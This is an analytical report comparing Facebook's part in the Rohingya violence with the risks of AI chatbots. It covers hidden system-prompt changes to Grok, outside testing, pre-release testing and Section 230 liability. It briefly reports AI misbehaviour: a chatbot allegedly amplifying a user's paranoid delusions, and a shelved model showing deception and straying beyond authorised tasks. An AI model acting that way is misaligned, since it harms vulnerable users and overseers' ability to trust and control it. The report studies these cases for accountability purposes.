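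Some of this secrecy is sensible. A description of the hacking tests could help someone build a model that passes them without being safe, and the partner names come from confidential customer lists. But the government says it cannot release even part of any record. It could probably publish a page that states who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object, without revealing either.

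Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. British government testers examined Fable's safeguards before its launch. If the framework limits such access, other countries will depend more on American testing. The executive order concentrates on hacking and doesn't require anyone to check for hate speech in Burmese, so an American official could approve a model that writes it.

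The Center for American Progress worries that the government could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release, or give one political party early access but not the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, similarly argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. Neither organisation reports a case of this happening, though a secret process would make one hard to find.

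### Governments as customers and partners

Facebook trained Duterte's campaign staff, then had to moderate his supporters' posts. AI companies have closer ties to governments than Facebook did because they also sell to them. Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, and the Department of Defense could threaten that business when the company refused to change its rules on military use. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

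This pressure and the dispute over it were at least public. Anthropic kept its rules and challenged the "supply-chain risk" label in court. But other companies could also see the consequences of refusing. If a company drops a rule before negotiations begin, journalists have no dispute to report.

xAI's promise to adapt Grok for the Philippines gave the Philippine government some say over the chatbot. The promise concerned pornography, and few Filipinos are likely to regard it as censorship. But once a company maintains a separate version for one country, it can add another restriction with little extra work, and users elsewhere will never see it.

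### How someone could change a model's political answers

An AI company can change its model's answers in several places, and outsiders can observe some of these more easily than others.

| Place | What the company does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards some kinds of answers and discourages others | Only the answers |
| System prompt | Adds hidden instructions before the user's first message | The instructions, if the company publishes them or someone extracts them |
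| Filter | Blocks certain questions or answers, perhaps in one country only | Refusals or missing answers |

A ministry that wants to suppress criticism on Threads has to find the posts and ask Meta to restrict them. Each post's author may notice and complain, which is how two Indonesian groups were able to count 127 cases. In an AI system, a single sentence in the system prompt can change the answers to millions of users at once. Because this doesn't remove anyone's posts, there are no authors to complain and no removals to count.

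The best-documented examples come from xAI and involve its owner, Elon Musk, more than a government. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that in February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Musk was working for Trump's administration at the time. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. There is no evidence that the White House asked for the instruction, but it protected a sitting president from criticism.

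Three months later Grok began to write about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May. The next day Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the Holocaust answers were a side effect of the change, because the altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general.

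People noticed these changes because they were clumsy. If Grok had given a slightly more favourable account of South African conspiracy theories only when someone asked about them, the change might have gone unnoticed for months. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often companies make more careful changes.

China's government openly restricts what chatbots may say. Its rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require their output to reflect "core socialist values", and the James Madison Institute describes the state as having a veto over what AI products may say. Refusals trained into a downloadable model can also carry over to products built on it. An Indonesian company's chatbot built on a Chinese model may refuse to discuss some subjects, although no Indonesian official asked for this and the company may not know.

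### Making hidden changes visible

After the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies whose system prompts were public at the time.

When users complained in July 2025 that Grok had moved to the right, a programmer could trace the shift to a newly changed system prompt because xAI had published it, Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times then measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from a survey by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

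By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. One of the instructions that pushed answers to the right was to be "politically incorrect". Elon Musk, xAI's owner, publicly complained that Grok was too "woke", but even he could not steer it precisely, at least with these methods. Later changes moved it back towards the centre, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

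A published prompt doesn't reveal everything that shapes a model's answers, though. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had altered the model's training or added a filter, or whether Grok had found different material when it searched the web or just answered differently by chance.

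The Decoder (2025) reports that in July 2025 the new Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, another case where the prompt was not the obvious cause. xAI responded by instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The main advantage of a published rule like this is that anyone can now ask Grok such questions and see whether it complies.

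Tests like these have to repeat each question because a chatbot may give different answers to the same words. Suppose a model mentions criticism of a president in 60 percent of its answers. Even if nobody changes anything, one answer from this week and one from next week will differ almost half the time in whether they mention it. But if the criticism appears in 16 of 20 answers one week and 8 of 20 the next, chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a hundred such comparisons.

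Testers can also swap the names in a question. They might ask a chatbot for the main arguments against the Philippine president, then against the vice president, and compare how often it refuses. Researchers could not do this with Facebook's old moderation decisions because they had no way to resubmit a post with a different target. The two politicians may deserve different answers, so a difference in refusal rates is a reason to investigate further but does not prove bias.

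These checks work only if someone asks about the affected topic from the affected country. A tester in California won't see a filter that applies only in Indonesia, and a general survey of 41 political questions would miss an instruction about one forest fire. Local groups such as SAFEnet, which already collects reports of restricted posts, would be better placed to write the questions and ask them every week from an Indonesian connection. They would need to start before a dispute, because without earlier answers they could not show that anything had changed.

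## Differences between a social network and an AI model

Nobody has measured how much of Myanmar's violence Facebook caused. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the chair of the UN fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role", according to the Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta*. The mission was more cautious in its written findings later that year. It called the role of social media "significant" and said that the link between posts and violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined", according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Irving notes that Facebook would not give the mission data on how hate speech had spread, so the mission could hardly examine the link itself.

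This uncertainty affects the comparison with AI. If Facebook's weak moderation did little harm, similarly weak safeguards at an AI company may also do little harm. If Facebook did serious harm mainly through something other than missed removals, an AI company could apply every lesson about moderation and still cause similar harm.

### Facebook's part in the violence

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it has held a state responsible for genocide (Solomon, 2026, *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*). The judges examined the army's network of Facebook pages and concluded that the hate campaign, together with discriminatory laws, had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". LiveLaw's *Myanmar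 Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) summarises this as hate speech having "contributed to genocidal acts", which is somewhat stronger than the court's wording. The court rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide.

The court used the posts mainly as evidence of what the army intended. A post can show a general's intentions even if it persuades nobody, so the ruling doesn't establish how many villages would have burned without Facebook.

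Many probably would have. Soldiers follow orders, and the army had its own television stations and newspapers. The Rohingya refugees Amnesty International interviewed said that relations with their neighbours got much worse from 2012 onwards. Only about 1 percent of the population used the internet then, so Facebook can't have started that decline, though it may have deepened it.

Facebook is more likely to have influenced civilians than soldiers. Crystal points out that local Rakhine men joined the army's attacks on Rohingya communities, and suggests that hateful posts may have helped make this acceptable. The Mandalay riots are a clearer example because they began within days of a specific false rumour on Facebook.

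The timing of Facebook activity alone is weak evidence that Facebook caused violence, because activity would be just as high if Facebook were only reflecting it. The researcher Raymond Serrato studied 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha, a radical Buddhist nationalist organisation. Interactions rose by 200 percent around 24 and 25 August 2017, when Rohingya militants attacked security posts, but people may simply have been reacting to the attacks.

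Scholars disagree about the link between speech and violence. *Deadly posts* (Tay Zar Myo Win and Phyu Phyu Thi, 2025) reviews work on "dangerous speech", meaning expression that raises the risk that an audience will accept or commit violence against another group. The definition refers to risk because people who attack others usually have several motives. Other researchers make stronger claims. One study of 135 to 163 countries between 2000 and 2017 linked politicians' hate speech to domestic terrorism, but it is hard to rule out in such comparisons that a worsening conflict produced both. Irving mentions a study of anti-refugee violence in Germany which suggested that Facebook had made ordinary people more prone to attack foreigners. This makes an effect in Myanmar more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect was in a country where the army itself organised the violence.

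Posts can also do harm without persuading anyone. Tay Zar Myo Win and Phyu Phyu Thi interviewed 13 people from civil society groups and the media, and read 32 monitoring reports on social media since the 2021 coup. They concluded that most people in Myanmar don't believe the army's propaganda, and that it mainly serves to frighten opponents. Pro-army channels on Telegram publish the names and locations of activists, which can do harm even if only a few police officers read them. Crystal reports that the authorities arrested some of these activists shortly afterwards.

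Facebook probably made violence against the Rohingya somewhat more likely and more acceptable, without causing most of it. That is still serious, because the violence drove out more than 700,000 people.

### Ranking and missed removals

Amnesty International argues that Facebook did more harm by promoting hateful posts than by failing to delete them. Facebook's software ranked posts higher in a user's feed if the user was likely to react to them, because this kept people on the site and let Facebook show them more advertisements. A false story about a Muslim plot draws more comments than a recipe, so the software shows it to more people, who add comments of their own. The person who posted it also learns which kind of post gets attention.

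Amnesty describes a set of stickers that Facebook released for Panzagar, or "flower speech", a peace campaign in Myanmar. Users could put the stickers on hateful posts to object to them. According to an activist who promoted the campaign, Facebook's ranking software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people.

Much of Amnesty's other evidence comes from the Facebook Papers. In 2016 the company's researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. According to a July 2019 document, Facebook acted on about 2 percent of hate speech. In December 2019 an employee wrote that Facebook would never remove everything harmful but could at least stop magnifying it.

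Suppose, for example, that users write 1,000 hateful posts. Each would reach 100 people without any promotion, but the site's ranking system raises that to 500, so together the posts get 500,000 views. If the company deletes 5 percent of the posts before anyone sees them, it prevents 25,000 views. If it stops the extra promotion instead, it prevents 400,000. It would have to delete four in five posts to prevent as many.

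Amnesty does not show that ranking had anything like this effect in Myanmar. Most of the documents it quotes are about Facebook in general, and several date from after 2017. Ranking also did not create the audience for the army chief's office, since millions of people had chosen to follow its page. The two causes are also hard to separate, because Facebook could demote hateful posts in particular only if its software recognised them, and it mostly couldn't do that in Burmese.

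Facebook could have made some changes without reading any Burmese, such as giving comments and shares less weight when ranking posts in Myanmar. If ranking was the main problem, those changes would have helped more than another hundred reviewers. The shortage of reviewers would still be a failure, but a less important one.

The nearest equivalent to feed ranking in a chatbot is what its maker rewards during training. If people prefer answers that agree with them, and the company trains the model on those preferences, the model may learn to flatter a user who hates his neighbours. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) describes a suit over a Connecticut man who allegedly killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had "validated and amplified" his paranoid delusions for months. Edelson is the law firm that brought the suit, so this is one side's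 account. If it is accurate, ChatGPT's effect on this man was similar to the effect of Facebook's ranking on large groups of people.

An AI company should check whether its training rewards the model for telling people what they want to hear, as well as adding the extra filters that Facebook's moderation alone would suggest. It can change that reward for every language at once.

### One reader at a time

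Facebook can show a single post to a million people, while a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked. This makes a repeat of what happened in Myanmar less likely. Someone who gets ChatGPT to write abuse about the Rohingya still has to post it somewhere, and the High Five operation suggests that hardly anyone will notice it unless the person posting already has followers.

Unlike a word processor, an AI company's model can suggest arguments and invent a false story. The company can also see the prompts unless the user has downloaded the model, whereas the maker of a word processor normally can't see what people write with it. These differences weaken an objection some critics could raise, that a chatbot is closer to a word processor than to a social network, and that hardly anyone would blame the maker of a word processor for a hateful leaflet.

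Carozza and Nossel, the Oversight Board members who urge AI companies to learn from social media, acknowledge that chatbots and social networks differ. Moderators mainly decide what users may post, whereas disputes about chatbots concern what the company's product tells the user. Carozza and Nossel still expect many of the same questions about wording and local context to arise. Their jobs give them some incentive to think moderation experience is valuable elsewhere, but their argument is sound where it concerns rules, because an AI company also has to decide when "kalar" is a slur and when it is part of the word for a chair.

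They also propose that companies bring in more human experts during wars and disasters, so that false information doesn't feed violence. They add that OpenAI's products are available in over 150 countries, but everyone on the mental health council it set up in 2025 was from North America except for one Briton.

Human Rights Myanmar's *Risks of creative AI in Myanmar* argues that AI could be worse than Facebook was. The hatred of 2017 spread mostly as text, but AI can now produce songs, pictures and films. People may find these more convincing, and their origin is harder to trace. A nationalist message hidden in a film might also escape critics who know how to answer a false news story. The group gives no example from Myanmar of AI-made hate material that led to violence, so this is a warning about what could happen. The danger also depends on social media, because AI-made material still has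 to reach an audience.

Even without a feed, a chatbot can spread a falsehood to many people. If a model has learned a false account of Rohingya history, it may give much the same account to everyone who asks about it in Burmese. Ten thousand users would read it in separate conversations, each thinking they had asked a neutral source. Nobody would see it go viral, because no single answer would spread.

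Because a chatbot talks with each user separately, it is less likely than a social network to start a sudden outbreak of violence like the Mandalay riots. This separation does much less to prevent a slow change in what people believe, though there is no good evidence yet that chatbots have caused such a change in Myanmar.

### Public posts and private chats

Outsiders could document what went wrong in Myanmar because most of the posts were public. The UN mission listed over 150 accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech. Reuters collected more than 1,000 items, and the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, a non-profit, monitored hate speech for two years and noticed that it was becoming more targeted and militaristic. The UN mission even used a post by the army chief, which called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job", to support its finding of genocidal intent, Irving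 notes. ("Bengali" is the term that officials use to imply that the Rohingya are foreigners.)

None of these groups could have done this with private chats. Even the violent messages that spread through Messenger in September 2017 reached many people who could complain, but only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may be happy with it.

What the public knows about dangerous chats comes mainly from leaks, lawsuits and the companies. A newspaper revealed OpenAI's debate over the Tumbler Ridge account. The law firm Edelson PC has asked OpenAI how many other such cases it knows of. The firm also invites families to look for evidence in a dead relative's account, which they can sometimes get into. But this evidence comes mostly from people who have died or killed someone and whose relatives have lawyers, so it would never include a Burmese speaker whom a chatbot had made slightly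 more hostile to Muslims.

Companies could publish more, but they have good reasons to keep the chats private. People in Myanmar could go to prison for what they type. A company could instead let a few independent researchers run approved searches on its computers and take away only totals, such as how often users asked the model in Burmese to write abuse about a religious group and how often it complied. The company would need to be careful even with totals from small communities, where a rare request might identify someone.

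People outside an AI company can test its chatbot's answers themselves, whereas nobody outside Facebook could feed test posts into its ranking software. Faults are therefore easier to find in an AI model than in a social media feed, although it is harder to find out whom they have hurt.

The privacy of chatbot conversations makes a long, unnoticed failure more likely. It also makes it harder to meet the third condition for a prediction, that early cases are already visible. A lack of documented cases in Burmese is therefore weaker evidence of safety for chatbots than it would have been for Facebook.

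### Testing before release

An AI company can test a model before anyone outside uses it, and can decide not to release it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In April, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards.

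Facebook took no comparable step before it grew in Myanmar, and commissioned its human rights assessment of the country only after the mass killings. Human Rights Myanmar says that technology companies have repeatedly launched products there without adequate checks. It wants AI companies to assess the risks with independent experts before launch and to repeat the assessment at fixed intervals.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up sales, at least for a while, which suggests that they take the tests seriously. But judging by the reasons they gave publicly, neither decision had anything to do with hate speech or local politics. Companies test most carefully for dangers that could be catastrophic anywhere, such as hacking. A model could pass every hacking test and still write an article in Javanese blaming Chinese Indonesians for a riot.

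Few of the developers' reports that Yong and colleagues reviewed described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Even a company that tests many languages must decide which failures are bad enough to delay a release. For example, its model might refuse 99 percent of hateful requests in English but only 80 percent in Burmese, while earning most of its money outside Myanmar. No company is publicly known to have delayed a model because it failed in a less widely spoken language.

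Testing can also miss dangers that arise from later events. A model that Burmese experts approve in March may not recognise a slur that people start using in June. The experts would have to test it again after an election is called or fighting breaks out, which is the purpose of Human Rights Myanmar's fixed testing intervals.

A company may skip testing its AI model before launch. A simple test would have revealed that Grok could undress people in photos.

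Release tests should considerably lower the predicted risk of safeguard failure for the dangers that companies measure, but barely lower it for other dangers. They also let AI companies hold back a product with much less disruption to users than Facebook could have. Once 18 million people in Myanmar relied on Facebook, withdrawing it would have cut many of them off from news and their relatives. When an AI company delays a new model by two weeks, people usually keep using the old one.

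### Who can sue

Rohingya refugees have so far failed to hold Facebook liable in American courts. Two women filed a proposed class action in California that sought at least $150 billion. A district court dismissed it because they had sued too late. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026 in *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, but it relied instead on Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service is not legally the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides.

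The court asks three questions in such cases. The first is whether Facebook is an interactive computer service, which neither side disputed. The second is whether the claim treats the company as a publisher. The women said that Facebook had encouraged and promoted extreme posts and had given Burmese speakers no way to report them. The judges answered that monitoring posts is a publisher's work, and that the court's earlier decisions treat recommending posts the same way. The third is whether someone else provided the information. Users had written the posts, and the judges compared Facebook's part to supplying blank text boxes.

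The women also argued that Myanmar's law should apply. Their own expert could not find a single case there about a social media company.

Two of the three judges thought that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon would have let the claims proceed if earlier decisions had not bound the panel. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, thought the women would probably lose even without those decisions, because he doubted that Facebook counts as a "product". *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) defends the law and calls the facts "a straightforward Section 230 situation" despite the tragedy. If that is right, AI companies may be able to draw a moral lesson from Facebook's failures in Myanmar, but not a legal one.

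In May the women asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. No decision appears to have been reported.

Meta has done less well in suits about its effects on young people. It lost one before a jury, and argued in June that the verdict should be overturned under Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August the same appeals court refused to stop a trial over features that allegedly make children use Instagram and Facebook too much. The court said that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't protect a company from being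 sued. American law may be moving towards holding companies responsible for how they design their platforms.

AI companies are more exposed to legal liability than social networks because a chatbot writes its own answers, so OpenAI would find it hard to say that somebody else provided the text. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree Section 230 will not protect chatbots. Companies have other defences. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, has invoked the constitutional right to free speech in a case about a 14-year-old's suicide.

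| Claim | Who wrote the words | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook promoted hate against the Rohingya | Users | Yes, for now |
| Instagram's features harm children | The claim concerns design | Disputed |
| A chatbot encouraged a suicide or a killing | The model | Probably not |
| A company did not report a dangerous user | The user | Unclear |

In August 2025, Edelson PC, which also represents the Rohingya women, filed what it calls the first major wrongful death suit against OpenAI. The firm represents the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of talking to ChatGPT, and says OpenAI's own system repeatedly flagged his messages. Critics of OpenAI's conduct in the Tumbler Ridge case object mostly to its silence, and much less to anything ChatGPT wrote, so the dozens of suits over it may instead depend on whether a company that reads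 a threat has a duty to warn somebody. Section 230 was not written for private conversations.

The threat of such suits gives AI companies a stronger reason to be careful than Facebook had in 2014, but it may also make them too careful. A company afraid of being sued could refuse to discuss suicide with someone who needs help, or block an entire subject in a language its staff can't read.

The right to sue would help people in Myanmar much less than it would help a parent in California, who starts with far more evidence if they have their child's chat history. If someone used a chatbot to write posts against a village and a mob later burned it, the villagers would have to find out that a model wrote the posts, identify which one, and prove that the posts caused the attack. They would have to do this before the time limit for suing expired, probably from a refugee camp.

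Courts elsewhere may offer another route. In Kenya, people affected by the war in Tigray are suing Meta for promoting hate and seeking about $1.6 billion for victims, according to Crystal. Rohingya refugees also began a case in Britain in 2021. Others asked Meta, without going to court, for $1 million for education in the camps in Bangladesh, but the company refused, though it earned about that much every half hour in 2017.
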